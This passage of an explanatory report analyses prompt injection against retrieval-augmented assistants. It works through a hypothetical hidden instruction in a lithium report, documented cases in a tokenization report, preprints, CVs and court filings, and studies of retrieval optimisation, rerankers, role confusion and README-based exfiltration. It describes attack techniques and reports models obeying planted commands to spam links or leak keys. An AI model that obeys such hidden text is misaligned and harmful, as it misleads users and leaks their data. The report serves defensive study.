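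These rates measure extraction, retrieval and obedience together, and they come from older small and mid-sized open models such as Llama 3 and Mistral 7B. Current models might follow planted instructions far less often, for reasons covered in a later section. The benefit of cleaning should carry over better to current models, since cleaning happens before the text reaches any model.

### The RWA.io report

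A case that resembles Larkmoor's in most respects came to light in April 2026. RWA.io, a company that deals in data on real-world assets traded as digital tokens, had published a report on tokenized bank deposits, which are deposits recorded as tokens on a shared digital ledger. The finance writer Turrin reports in *I Found a Prompt Injection Attack* that the cover contained a request in transparent text for anyone summarising the report to reflect the company's positive role and present it as the recommended solution. Page 9 contained another request in transparent text, worded as an editorial note, for the main conclusions to cite the company's platform as their primary source.

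Turrin had recommended the report to his readers and posted the PDF on LinkedIn before he learned about the hidden text from Pilsoo Kim, a senior researcher at the Korea Financial Telecommunications and Clearings Institute. Kim had converted the file to plain text for his work with a research database and immediately noticed the two passages. Turrin, who still thinks well of the report, is a knowledgeable reader who passed it on without knowing about the hidden text. An analyst at the wealth manager might do the same with the Larkmoor file.

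RWA.io's chief executive told Turrin that the company had not known about the hidden text, accepted that it was accountable and was trying to find out where the text came from. Turrin believes the company and suspects someone it had hired to edit or format the report, but he offers no document or name. The text served the company's interests, which is equally consistent with an overeager contractor, an employee acting alone or a decision by management.

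To test whether the hidden text worked, Turrin then uploaded the PDF to four AI assistants and asked each for the recommended solution or leading source in the field of real-world assets. SuperGrok and ChatGPT named RWA.io. Gemini named the Canton Network, a blockchain for financial institutions. Claude named RWA.io but warned that the file contained hidden instructions to promote it. Turrin concludes that the text worked on two of the four.

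The test can't support that conclusion. He asked each assistant once, and the same assistant can answer the same question differently on another try. His question also used the language of the hidden text, which he says was deliberate, so it invited the very answer the text supplied. A client is more likely to ask for a summary. Above all, RWA.io wrote the report, and an assistant that had read only the visible pages might have named the company anyway, especially since its name contains the abbreviation for the field. To separate the two influences, he would have needed a second copy of the PDF without the hidden text:

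effect = P(names RWA.io | original file) − P(names RWA.io | cleaned file)

Turrin has one observation per assistant for the first term and none for the second. He also uploaded the file, which skipped publication and retrieval, so even a well-measured effect would apply only to people who give an assistant the report themselves.

The transparent text must have survived extraction in at least one major product, because Claude's warning described instructions it could not have known about without receiving them. Claude said the instructions were in the file's metadata, but Turrin found them on the pages, so Claude may have guessed their location. The other three assistants' answers don't show whether they received the hidden text.

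### Hidden text in preprints, CVs and court filings

In July 2025 *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers had hidden instructions in papers on arXiv, a large preprint server, to influence reviewers who ask an AI system for its opinion of a manuscript. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found 18 such papers, though the true number may be higher because authors can remove the text after the review. The instructions were in white or microscopic text and ranged from a simple demand for a positive review to a detailed evaluation scheme. Some authors said they had meant to catch reviewers who were secretly using AI. According to Search Engine Journal, Lin rejects this explanation because a trap would tell the AI not to review the paper, whereas these instructions all favoured the author.

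A far larger count comes from *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 196,682 CVs from the recruitment company hireEZ, presented at the USENIX Security conference. The study's detector first looked for text that was tiny, nearly the colour of its background or otherwise invisible on the page. A language model then judged whether each piece looked like an attempt to manipulate the screening. The detector flagged 2,030 CVs, about 1%.

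In the two collections that made up the sample, 90.5% and 95.7% of the flagged CVs contained no instruction, only hidden content such as lists of skills, invented experience or the text of the job advertisement. Roughly 140 CVs, or one in 1,400 of the sample, contained a command. The other flagged CVs are closer to the old keyword trick. The detector found hidden text in 0.6% to 0.8% of CVs from the second half of 2019 onwards, when few employers could have been using language models, so applicants were presumably trying to satisfy software that matched keywords. The share rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in late 2025.

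Zhang, Jiang and colleagues call the 1% a conservative lower bound, but their checks don't rule out a lower or higher figure. They estimate that about one flagged CV in seven was a false alarm, often caused by a decorative element or a leftover from file conversion. According to a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, *В 1% резюме нашли скрытые prompt-инъекции*, the researchers also caution that an applicant may simply have used a template that already contained hidden text. They examined 100 of the 61,151 CVs that two detectors had both cleared and found nothing hidden, but that result is still compatible with a miss rate of up to about 3%, or some 1,800 missed cases.

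There are few court cases, but they are unusually well documented. In May 2026 a labour court in Parauapebas, Brazil, penalised lawyers for putting white text in a statement of claim that instructed AI systems to contest the claim only superficially and leave its documents unchallenged. The lawyers were probably targeting their opponents' software, since it is the defendant who contests a claim. The Brazilian law firm Elias, Matias Advogados interprets it that way in *Institutional AI and Sanctions* (2026) and gives the penalty as 10% of the value of the claim. Sagin's *Quando a petição vira armadilha* gives that value as R$842,500.87, which would make the penalty about R$84,000. The OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026) records a second Brazilian case two months later, in Bahia.

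In July 2026, Matthew Elliott, who was representing himself in a Connecticut case against a chain of weight-loss surgery clinics, filed a motion containing instructions in tiny white type for any AI model reviewing the document to agree with it. Search Engine Journal reports that the text was discovered because the filings had more white space than usual. After the court ordered him to explain himself, he hid further messages in his replies. According to the judge's decision, which Techdirt's *Prompt injection* quotes at length, he described the first text as an audit of the court's AI systems and the later ones as a joke. The judge withdrew his right to file electronically, and QLS Proctor's *Self rep sanctioned for hiding AI prompts in pleadings* (2026) reports that he must now bring paper copies to the clerk's office. Paper is an effective remedy because software reading a printed page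 has only the same marks to read as the judge.

### Whether any of it worked

None of these discoveries shows that a hidden instruction changed a decision. For the preprints, the nearest evidence comes from experiments with conflicting results. *Publish to Perish* (2025) gave a language model a hidden prompt taken from one of the papers. The model wrote a positive review, but it had also done so without the prompt, and it did not follow the instruction to leave out negative points. *ChatGPT: Excellent Paper! Accept It* (2025) summarises a larger test on 1,000 conference papers. White text raised the ratings strongly, but here too, many of the models already leaned towards acceptance without it.

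A study by Torrielli and colleagues at the University of Turin avoids this problem. According to Search Engine Journal, they ran 100 real papers through ChatGPT and Gemini, collected 42,000 outputs and steered the reviews in a positive direction more than 98% of the time. The same objection could apply to that result alone, but other hidden instructions told the model to refuse the task or to direct the reviewer to an outside web address, and these also worked more than 98% of the time on both systems. A model has no ordinary reason to do either when asked to review a paper, so the hidden text must have caused it. The researchers wrote the instructions themselves and gave each paper directly to the model, so their results show that a hidden instruction can control a review, but not whether any of the 18 preprints benefited from one.

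The effect of the hidden instructions in the CVs is unknown, because the hireEZ records don't include hiring decisions and Zhang, Jiang and colleagues chose not to test the attacks on working recruitment systems. *ResumeShield* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which hidden self-promotion raised an applicant's ranking, provided that the candidates were of similar quality and few of them used it. When many did, the advantage disappeared. The Larkmoor attacker would also benefit from being one of few, as long as rival lithium producers hadn't planted instructions of their own.

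The hidden instructions in the court filings appear to have failed outright. In Brazil, an AI tool called Galileu flagged the text and alerted the judge, according to an announcement by the regional labour court that developed the tool, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Galileo* (2026). The Connecticut court said that it did not use AI to review filings (Smith, 2026, *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection*), so the instruction had no model there to act on. Smith notes that opposing lawyers are more likely than a judge to run a filing through AI software, but the record doesn't show whether Elliott's opponents did.

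Two detected failures are weak evidence of how often such attempts fail, because the public hears about a filing only after someone has found the hidden text.

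## Getting the planted passage retrieved

Suppose the Larkmoor report is in the collection with its hidden text intact. When the client asks about lithium mining, the wealth manager's assistant gives the language model only the best-matching passages, perhaps five out of a million. The hidden instruction can affect the answer only if it is in one of those five.

### Scoring passages against a question

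Most retrievers compare embeddings by cosine similarity. If we picture an embedding as an arrow in a space of many dimensions, cosine similarity depends on the angle between two arrows u and v:

sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

The numerator multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the products. The denominator is the product of the arrows' lengths, and dividing by it makes the result depend only on their directions. The result is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite arrows. For example, the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

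Let s(d) be the similarity between the client's question and passage d, and let D be the set of clean passages. Ties aside, a retriever that returns the best K passages will include a planted passage p if:

|{d ∈ D : s(d) > s(p)}| ≤ K − 1

To be retrieved, the planted passage must score higher than the Kth-best clean passage, but it doesn't have to be the best match. The following example uses invented scores and K = 5.

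| Passage | Similarity to the client's question |
|---|---|
| Analyst's note on lithium producers | 0.83 |
| News article on mining funds | 0.80 |
| Analyst's note on commodities in pensions | 0.78 |
| **Larkmoor report passage containing the instruction** | **0.76** |
| Web page on how lithium mining works | 0.74 |
| Larkmoor's filing on its debt | 0.71 |
| News article on battery recycling | 0.66 |
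| **The instruction on its own** | **0.22** |

If the attacker publishes only the instruction, it scores 0.22, because a command to an AI system has little in common with a question about lithium. All six clean passages score higher, so the instruction isn't retrieved. If the same instruction is inside a passage of the report, the passage scores 0.76. Only three clean passages score higher, so it is retrieved and replaces the lowest-scoring of the five clean passages that would otherwise be retrieved, in this case the filing on Larkmoor's debt. The model then receives an instruction to leave out the debt and no passage that reports it.

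The instruction does cost the passage something. Suppose that the passage would score 0.79 without it, and that the instruction takes up a share w of the text. As a rough approximation, the combined score is a weighted average:

s ≈ (1 − w) × 0.79 + w × 0.22

At w = 5% this gives the 0.76 in the table. Once the instruction exceeds about 14% of the passage, the score drops below 0.71 and the passage loses its place in the results. Real embedding models don't mix text this neatly, but the approximation shows why a relevant passage is more likely to be retrieved with a short instruction than with a long one.

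### Passage boundaries, keyword search and reranking

Software cuts each report into passages, either after a fixed number of words or at headings and paragraph breaks. Neither of the two main studies discussed below measured how the position of these cuts affects an attack, so the next two paragraphs are inference from how the software works.

Splitting a document into passages can separate the planted instruction from the text that makes it relevant. For example, the RWA.io report had transparent text on its cover. In an index, that text would probably share a passage with the title and opening lines, which might match a question about the company but not a detailed question whose answer is on a later page. An attacker who doesn't know where the wealth manager's software will split the report can't be sure which visible sentences will be in the same passage as the instruction. The splits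 matter less in systems that also fetch neighbouring passages, or that give the model the whole document when one passage matches.

Passage length also changes the instruction's share of the text. A 30-word instruction makes up 10% of a 300-word passage and 30% of a 100-word one. By the rough formula above, the longer passage would score 0.73 and be retrieved, while the shorter one would score 0.62 and would not.

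Many systems use keyword search alongside or instead of embeddings. The standard method, BM25, scores a passage by the words it shares with the question, giving more weight to rare words and adjusting for the passage's length. A passage about lithium investment would score well on a question that contains "lithium", whereas a bare instruction would again share almost no words with the question. A hybrid system combines keyword and embedding scores, so text that does well on only one of them may not be retrieved.

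A reranker then reorders the candidates. Some rerankers are models trained only to process a question and a passage together and score the passage's relevance. Others are general language models prompted to sort a list of passages. A language model used this way processes the planted instruction before the answering model does and may follow it, so attackers can target the reranker too.

### Chang and colleagues: adding text that secures retrieval

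Most experiments on planted instructions have made retrieval certain. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) describes some of the ways, such as planting the instruction in the latest email and having the user ask about the "latest email", or using a collection that contains only the planted document. To test planted text that has to compete with other documents, Chang and colleagues used 11 collections from BEIR, a standard set of search tests covering subjects such as medicine, finance and general knowledge. The largest contains 8.8 million documents. They took 100 questions from each collection, planted one item per question and checked whether it appeared in the top five results.

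The test instruction told the model to give a fixed one-word reply and was unrelated to the subject of any question. On its own, it never ranked in the top five results in any of the 11 collections. Earlier work usually put the user's question in front of the instruction. This helped on some collections, but on ArguAna, a collection of debate arguments, the retriever returned the text for only about 20% of questions.

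Chang and colleagues split the planted text into two parts, one used only to get the passage retrieved and one that carries the instruction. To find wording for the retrieval part, a program proposes many short strings and scores how well each one, combined with the instruction, matches the target question. It uses the best strings to propose the next batch, and repeats this for a fixed number of rounds. The attacker needs to be able to send text to the embedding model and receive embeddings, as any paying customer can, but doesn't need access to the model's internals or the document collection.

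The researchers prove that the search finds a nearly optimal string if each word adds to the score independently of the others. This condition holds only approximately in practice, but many embedding models combine the contributions of individual words so that word order matters little.

With a retrieval part only a few words long, the planted item reached the top five for 94% of questions on average. The rate was 97.8% on FiQA, a collection of financial questions and answers and the closest of the 11 to the Larkmoor case. The paper's abstract overstates the rate as nearly 100% across all 11 collections, since it was 77.5% on ArguAna and 74% on MS MARCO, a collection of web passages. Longer retrieval text generally raised both above 80%.

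They also tried eight embedding models on FiQA, from small open models to commercial services by OpenAI, Voyage AI and Alibaba. The planted item reached the top five for 90% of questions with OpenAI's model and 100% with the other seven. Every figure is a multiple of ten, which suggests that the comparison used far fewer than 100 questions, perhaps only ten. The difference between 90% and 100% therefore means little, but the results are still good evidence that newer or larger embedding models offer no protection by themselves.

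The search cost about $0.21 per target question with OpenAI's or Voyage's model and at most $0.76 with Alibaba's. That covers one planted item for one known question, but the Larkmoor attacker doesn't know how clients will phrase theirs. Preparing for a thousand wordings would cost about $210 at the lower rate, and the attacker would also have to get a thousand items into the collection, or fewer if some wordings could share an item. When the researchers used software to reword the questions, the retrieval rate fell by less than ten percentage points in most collections, and an adaptive version of the attack made up the loss. However, rewording keeps a question's meaning, while clients may ask different questions. One may ask whether lithium suits a pension and another which miners pay dividends, and the researchers didn't test whether one item could be retrieved for both.

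### What made retrieval harder

The size of a collection made no visible difference. Planted items did as well among the 5.4 million documents of FEVER, a fact-checking collection, as among the 58,000 of FiQA. Success depended on how well the clean documents matched the question. Chang and colleagues measured this by the similarity score of the fifth-ranked clean document, which the planted item has to beat. On NFCorpus, a medical collection, that score averaged about 0.64 and the attack always succeeded. On MS MARCO, it averaged 0.75 for questions where the attack succeeded and 0.82 where it failed.

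Five good notes on lithium as a retirement investment might keep the wealth manager's assistant from retrieving the Larkmoor report, but even a million irrelevant documents would make no difference. An assistant is most exposed when clients ask about something the firm's own analysts haven't covered.

An attacker may also optimise the text for the wrong embedding model. Within Alibaba's Qwen family, text built for one model reached the top five on another for 80–100% of questions. Text built for any of the seven non-OpenAI models reached the top five on OpenAI's model for only 0–30% of questions, but text built for OpenAI's model averaged 74% across all eight models, including its own. Chang and colleagues conclude that a successful attacker probably needs to know, or guess well, which kind of embedding model the target uses. Neither the wealth manager's clients nor the Larkmoor attacker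 can look this up.

When the researchers moved the retrieval text away from the start of the planted item, most models still returned it for more than half of the questions, but the rate for OpenAI's model fell from 80% to almost zero. They could recover much of the loss by optimising the text for its new position. An outsider can't easily do that when unknown software splits the report into passages, because they can't predict where in a passage the text will fall.

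The researchers tested only retrieval by embeddings, and they say that adding hybrid search or a reranker might weaken the attack. The near-perfect rates are strong evidence against relying on embedding search as a safeguard, but they don't show how often the attack would succeed against a system that uses either one.

### From retrieval to an answer

For their RAG test, Chang and colleagues used small and mid-sized open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Vicuna families, with up to 32 billion parameters. There are 11 models according to the paper's text but 12 in its results chart. An attack counted as successful if the model gave the fixed one-word reply when the planted item was in the collection, but not when it was absent.

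The paper describes success rates as often close to 100%. That fits some collections, but on FiQA individual models' rates ranged from 30% to 80% and averaged about 61%. Almost every planted item for FiQA reached the top five results, so most failures must have happened at the answering model.

The researchers used the commercial models GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini only in a separate test with agents. They planted one email in a collection of real messages from the energy company Enron and asked ten questions about the firm's trading procedures. The agents often rewrote a question before searching, as many assistants do. In one version of the test, this rewriting reduced the retrieval rate to about 60% for text that merely repeated the user's question, but the optimised text was still retrieved every time.

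Near-perfect retrieval led to very different results depending on what the instruction asked for:

- When it told a single agent to give a fixed answer, GPT-4o did so in at most 16% of runs and GPT-4o-mini in at most 4%.
- When it told a single agent to email a suspicious link to all of the user's contacts, GPT-4o complied in more than 90% of runs.
- When it asked for a program that would send out a private access key, GPT-4o ran it in 2–4% of runs as a single agent and in up to 80% when several agents shared the work.

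The researchers suggest that, in the group, the agent that ran the program trusted a teammate's request and never saw the email. The paper's abstract highlights the 80% figure, but the fixed-answer test, where the rates were low, is closer to Larkmoor's aim of changing what an assistant tells a client. The parallel is inexact because asking for a one-word reply to a detailed question is far stranger than asking for a favourable mention of a real company.

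### Yin and colleagues: altering a document that already ranks

*Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reached a more sceptical conclusion about attempts to make a shopping assistant recommend a particular product. Earlier experiments had reported success rates of around 80% for the strongest attacks, but those experiments gave the altered product listing directly to the answering model.

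The researchers instead built a three-stage system and ran it on Amazon product listings. A retriever, using either keywords or embeddings, selected ten listings. A language model reranked them and passed the top five to another copy of the same model, which recommended three products. For each of 200 searches per retriever, the researchers altered the listing that the reranker had originally put in tenth place and rebuilt the index. In a second set of tests, they altered the one in sixth place. Neither listing would have reached the second model unaltered, so an attack had to keep the listing among the retriever's ten results and move it into the reranker's top five.

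They tested seven attacks of three kinds. One attack adds a fixed command to ignore the task and follow the attacker. In three others, a language model writes promotional text and revises it in response to the system's answers. Two of these are CORE-review, which presents the text as a product review, and CORE-reason, which presents it as reasons to choose the product. The remaining three are gradient-based, meaning they use the answering model's internal calculations to select words that push it towards the desired output. The table gives results for listings that began in tenth place, averaged over the two retrievers.

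| Attack | Reached the reranker | Reached the answering model | Product recommended | Recommended when the listing skipped retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed command | 59.3% | 20.5% | 14.7% | 43.5% |
| CORE-review | 92.3% | 61.3% | 46.7% | 55.0% |
| CORE-reason | 94.8% | 67.5% | 53.5% | 49.5% |
| TAP, the third model-written attack | 88.3% | 43.0% | 40.2% | 56.7% |
| Three gradient-based attacks | 71–77% | 2–5% | 1–2% | 1–2% |

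The first stage removed about two-fifths of the listings that contained the fixed command. Yin and colleagues attribute this to dilution, where words unrelated to the product make the listing a worse match for the search. The surviving listings also tended to rank lower. Multiplying the 59.3% that survived by the 43.5% success rate without retrieval gives about 26%, but the measured rate was 14.7%, so the stages can't be treated as independent here.

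CORE-reason did slightly better with retrieval than without it. It tends to repeat the shopper's search several times in the added text, which improves the match. This works best for an attacker who knows the search in advance, as the attackers in this test did. The Larkmoor attacker could use likely phrases about lithium investment but couldn't repeat a question they hadn't seen.

The paper's figures suggest that the gradient-based attacks failed because they barely worked on the answering model in this setting, although the paper attributes their failure to the earlier stages. These attacks succeeded only 1–2% of the time even when the listing skipped retrieval. The rate was much the same for listings in tenth place in a separate comparison that also left out the reranker. Their failure is therefore weak evidence about how well retrieval works as a defence.

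The starting position made a large difference. For listings that began in sixth place, the fixed command succeeded 29% of the time, twice its rate from tenth place. The success rates for CORE-review and CORE-reason rose to 66% and 70%. A planted instruction works better in a document that already matches the question well than in one that barely makes the results.

### How the reranker changed the outcome

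To isolate the reranker's effect, Yin and colleagues gave the same ten listings to the answering model with and without reranking. The reranker increased the average success rate of the fixed command and the three model-written attacks by 25.5 percentage points, and that of the gradient-based attacks by 4.5 points. The first four attacks all rely on readable text, so the most likely explanation is that the planted text influenced the reranker as well as the answering model and raised its own listing's rank.

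Passing only the reranker's top five listings to the answering model then reduced success by an average of 4.6 points across the seven attacks. TAP lost 17 points because the reranker often ranked its listings sixth to tenth. The fixed command lost almost nothing because it usually forced its listing into the top five in this test, where every altered listing was certain to reach the reranker. In the full system, only about a third of its listings that reached the reranker went on to the answering model.

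An operator therefore can't assume that adding a reranker makes the system safer, because a language model used as the reranker may follow the planted instructions while sorting passages. A reranker that only computes relevance scores doesn't follow instructions, so it might be a better filter, but Yin and colleagues didn't test one.

### How well detectors found the altered listings

Yin and colleagues also tested three ready-made detectors. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 did well on the fixed command but found almost none of the CORE listings, which were the most successful in the full system. Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard also missed nearly all of the CORE listings. Text that promotes a product may contain few of the phrases these tools look for.

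The researchers then trained Prompt Guard further on altered and clean listings from 104 searches. They measured its F1 score, which combines the share of altered listings it caught with the share of its alarms that were correct. The retrained detector scored 96.9% when half of the test listings were altered. When about one in ten was altered, it scored 81.2%, and around 29% of its alarms were false.

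The paper concludes that such attacks are easy to detect, but its test mixture makes detection much easier than it would be in a real collection. The figures imply that the detector flagged roughly 3–4% of clean listings. The survey of Common Crawl described earlier found about eight pages with planted instructions per million. At that frequency, the same detector would raise 30,000 to 40,000 false alarms per million pages, which would contain only about eight real cases. The test also used new searches but familiar kinds of attack, none of them designed to evade the detector.

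### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

Chang and colleagues call planted instructions a practical and severe threat, but Yin and colleagues, who tested something different, say earlier work overstated the danger.

| | Chang and colleagues | Yin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker plants | A new item made for one question | An alteration to an existing product listing |
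| What the attacker optimises | The match with the question | Mostly the answer or recommendation |
| What counts as success | A fixed reply, or an action such as sending email | The product is among three recommendations |
| Reranker | None | A language model |
| Models that answer | Small and mid-sized open models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-8B only |

The two studies differ most in what the attack text was designed to do. Chang and colleagues searched for words that would get an irrelevant instruction retrieved. Most of the attacks in the product study came from research that assumed the planted text would be retrieved, so it isn't surprising that some of them hurt retrieval. The product study shows that existing attacks can fail in a fuller system, but it doesn't show how an attack designed for every stage of that system would perform. Its most successful method repeated the search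 terms, which suggests that such an attack could do well.

However, Yin and colleagues chose Qwen3-8B partly because earlier work had found it highly vulnerable to such attacks, and they used it as both reranker and answering model. More resistant models might have produced lower rates throughout. The researchers' listings also lacked customer ratings and sales records, which real shops can use in ranking and which an attacker can't easily fake.

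The studies agree that a plain command does not help retrieval. A command on its own never reached the top five, and adding one to an existing listing made that listing less likely to stay in the top ten.

### A report that is relevant in its own right

The Larkmoor report falls between the two designs. It is a new document, but its visible text is about the subject of the client's question. If the report matches the question well enough, the attacker may not need optimised wording.

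Chang and colleagues planted false text written to answer particular questions, following the set-up of PoisonedRAG, a study of false-content poisoning. Even without wording optimised for retrieval, the text reached the top five results for 46% of questions on MS MARCO, 56% on Natural Questions (based on real Google searches) and 100% on HotpotQA (multi-step questions about Wikipedia articles). These rates are not a direct estimate for Larkmoor, because the text contained no instruction and the researchers knew the questions. But they are far above the zero for a bare command, which shows that relevance alone can get a passage retrieved.

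An older study is closer to the Larkmoor case because its attackers wrote for a topic without knowing the exact questions. In *Backdoored Retrievers for Prompt Injection Attacks on Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Clop and Teglia (2024) had ChatGPT write a small set of relevant passages, added an instruction to them, and planted them in two collections, one of about 3,600 medical documents and one of more than five million documents on general subjects. The table shows how often at least one planted passage was retrieved.

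| Topic of the questions | Collection | In first place | In the top 5 | In the top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | Medical | 63% | 86% | 99% |
| Alzheimer's disease | General | 17% | 61% | 91% |
| Nutrition | Medical | 14% | 25% | 46% |
| Nutrition | General | 6% | 25% | 44% |

The researchers attribute the gap to the breadth of the topics. Questions about Alzheimer's disease nearly always contain its name, which a planted passage can match. Questions about nutrition may concern vitamins, weight loss or school meals, and they have no such word in common. The planted passages reached the top five for the same 25% of nutrition questions in both collections, although one collection was more than a thousand times larger.

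Nearly all clients' questions about lithium mining will contain the word "lithium", which makes them similar to the Alzheimer's questions. None of these studies tested this method on finance. If the results carry over, a relevant report would have a fair chance of being retrieved for questions about lithium mining and a poor chance for general questions about retirement savings. The 5% retrieval rate in the invented weak-retrieval case would then be too low for a question that names lithium, though perhaps not for one that only mentions pensions. Clop and Teglia counted a success if any of several planted passages was retrieved, so a single report might do worse.

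If the fixed command made the product listings less likely to be retrieved mainly by diluting their relevant text, the hidden instruction would reduce the report's chances of being retrieved by less. A product listing contains only a title and a few short points, so an added command can make up much of its text, while one or two hidden sentences are a small share of a report passage of several hundred words. This is also an inference, because neither study varied the proportion of relevant text to instruction.

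Retrieval also depends on where the assistant searches. If the report is already in an index of embeddings, the retriever ranks it by similarity, as described above. If the assistant searches the live web, the attacker's page must first rank well in a search engine, which uses links and reputation as well as words. Text optimised for an embedding model might help only later, if the assistant splits the fetched pages into passages and compares those with the question.

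A client might also ask about Larkmoor by name. Far fewer clean passages would match that question than a general one about lithium, so the planted passage could be retrieved with a lower score. But the company's own filings would match the question well, and the licensed feed could put the true debt figure into the same prompt as the instruction to omit it.

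## Why a language model follows instructions in retrieved text

If the retriever returns the Larkmoor passage, the model receives a prompt like the simplified one in the table, which uses the five highest-scoring passages from the invented retrieval example.

| Part of the prompt | Who wrote it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | The wealth manager | Be polite, cite sources, warn about risk |
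| Passage 1 | The firm's analyst | A comparison of lithium producers |
| Passage 2 | A journalist | The recent performance of mining funds |
| Passage 3 | The firm's analyst | The place of commodities in a pension |
| **Passage 4** | **The attacker** | **Accurate paragraphs on battery demand, with a request in the middle to present Larkmoor as the low-risk choice and leave out its debt** |
| Passage 5 | The owner of a website | How lithium mining works |
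| Question | The client | Whether lithium mining would suit part of a pension |

After text extraction, the planted request is no longer hidden, and the model receives it as ordinary words in the middle of passage 4. To ignore it, the model has to identify those words as coming from a third party with no authority over the answer.

### One sequence of tokens

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. At each step, it calculates how probable every possible next token is, given all the tokens so far:

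Pr(yₜ | x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the tokens of the prompt and y₁ to yₜ₋₁ are the tokens of the answer up to that point. Any of the x tokens can change the probabilities, including the few dozen the attacker wrote. A language model has no separate channel for instructions, whereas a program that looks up a customer in a database can send the command and the customer's name separately, so that the database never runs the name as a command.

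Developers label the parts of a prompt with special tokens, called role markers, that show where the operator's instructions, the user's message, the model's own words and the output of a tool such as a web search begin and end. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) traces these markers to a formatting trick. Early models sometimes responded to a question by adding another question, so people typed labels such as "User" and "Assistant" to show that an answer should come next. Developers later replaced the typed labels with tokens that only their software inserts, and came to rely on these tokens to signal how much the model should trust each part.

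A role marker is one more token in the sequence, and it affects the answer only to the extent that the model has learned in training to treat the text after it differently. It can't enforce a restriction regardless of what the model does, as an operating system can when it stops a program from opening another person's files.

Training also explains why the model tends to act on the planted request. Developers turn a text predictor into an assistant by showing it many examples of requests followed by helpful responses, and by rewarding it for carrying requests out. The model learns that an imperative sentence usually calls for action. Further training can teach it to make an exception for retrieved text, as a later section explains, but the exception can't be absolute. Some tasks, such as installing software according to its manual or filling in a form according to its notes, require the model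 to follow instructions in a document. The model therefore has to judge from the context which instructions belong to the task.

### Measuring whether models separate instructions from data

*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) introduced the first numerical measure of this ability. *ASIDE* (2025), a later paper that uses the same measure, describes the procedure. The test set contains 9,160 pairs, each made up of an instruction and some data to apply it to. The experimenters add a second, unrelated instruction, either beside the first instruction or inside the data, and compare the model's outputs. A model scores well if it carries out the added instruction in the first position and ignores it in the second. The score is in effect a fraction:

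separation = (added instructions obeyed only in the instruction part) / (added instructions obeyed in the instruction part)

Suppose a model follows 900 of 1,000 added instructions when they are in the instruction part, and follows 300 of those 900 when they are in the data. Its score is the share of the 900 that it ignores in the data, which is 600/900, or 67%. The test needs both positions because a model that ignored every added instruction would seem perfectly safe if tested only on the data, even though it could not do its job.

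The 2024 study tested nine models and found that none had a dedicated mechanism for telling instructions from data. Putting the instructions in the operator's part of the prompt and the data in the user's part didn't reliably separate them. Neither did better-worded prompts or extra training, at least in models that remained useful. Those models are now old, and the added instructions were harmless and irrelevant to the task. The score therefore measures whether a model will act on any stray instruction, not whether it will act on one that an attacker has written to suit the subject.

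### How models infer who is speaking

A model that follows instructions in a retrieved document may have correctly identified the source of the text and followed them anyway, or it may have misidentified the text as the user's. Scores based only on the model's output can't distinguish these cases, so Ye and colleagues examined the model's internal processing.

A model processing a prompt computes a long list of numbers for each token, which later stages of the calculation use. The researchers put identical copies of ordinary web text under five different role markers and trained a simple classifier to identify each token's marker from these numbers. Because the words were the same under every marker, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers.

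They then gave four open models 200 real conversations with users' messages wrongly placed under the marker for tool output. If the models relied on markers, the classifier should have identified almost all of this text as tool output. Instead, it gave the text a 76–88% probability of being the user's, depending on the model, and never more than about 20% of being a tool's. The style of the text had much more influence than the marker. In one model, text in the style of the model's own reasoning scored about 85% as reasoning whether it had the right marker, no marker or the marker for a user's message.

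The further a token was from the start of the prompt, the less the model internally represented it as part of the operator's instructions, and adding more operator markers did not change this. Ye and colleagues suggest that this explains an earlier finding that long operator instructions lose some of their authority.

To test whether such confusion affects behaviour, they planted a command to upload a private file in web pages that an agent had been asked to summarise. They surrounded the same command with 212 framings, some of which made claims about who was speaking. They then grouped 1,000 attempts by how strongly the classifier identified the command as the user's. The success rate was 2% in the lowest-scoring group and 70% in the highest. In another experiment, they used text that imitated a model's own reasoning to justify requests it would normally refuse. Rewording the text to remove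 that style while keeping the argument cut the success rate from 61% to 10%.

These controlled comparisons are better evidence than a simple correlation, because the command never changed and the framing must therefore have made the difference. But the researchers altered the text and not the internal numbers directly, so a framing that sounds like the user could be more persuasive for some other reason. They reduce this doubt by showing that the score still predicted success among framings that claimed the same speaker. The classifiers also cover only four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger commercial models may represent speakers differently.

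Ye and colleagues also argue, more speculatively, that when a model resists a planted command, it has usually recognised a familiar kind of attack from its training rather than recognising that the text came from a document. In their tests on agents, conventional planted commands succeeded in 0–2% of attempts on all but one model, while imitated reasoning, a new kind of attack, succeeded in 56–70% on the same models. These results fit their explanation, but the experiments don't rule out that a model has some sense of where text comes from and can lose track of it under a clever enough attack.

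An outsider can fake other clues about who is speaking besides style. According to *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), coding agents rely on the author's name when deciding whether to trust a comment, and an attacker could forge that name in three widely used agents.

### Planted text that poses as part of the task

Some planted instructions openly tell the model to abandon its task and do something else. Others seem to be part of the task, like the hidden passage in the RWA.io report, which was worded as an editorial note on what the main conclusions should cite. A client who asks for a summary wants the model to decide what to emphasise, and such a note can look like help with that decision. It also bears little resemblance to familiar attacks, so if Ye and colleagues are right about how models resist, it should be harder for a model to reject than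 an open command to disobey.

In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested such instructions in README files, the setup guides that accompany software projects. They collected 500 real files, added a step to each that would send a private file to an outside server, and had an agent install the software. Three annotators checked that each added step looked plausible in its file. The researchers counted an attack as successful only when the private data actually left the computer.

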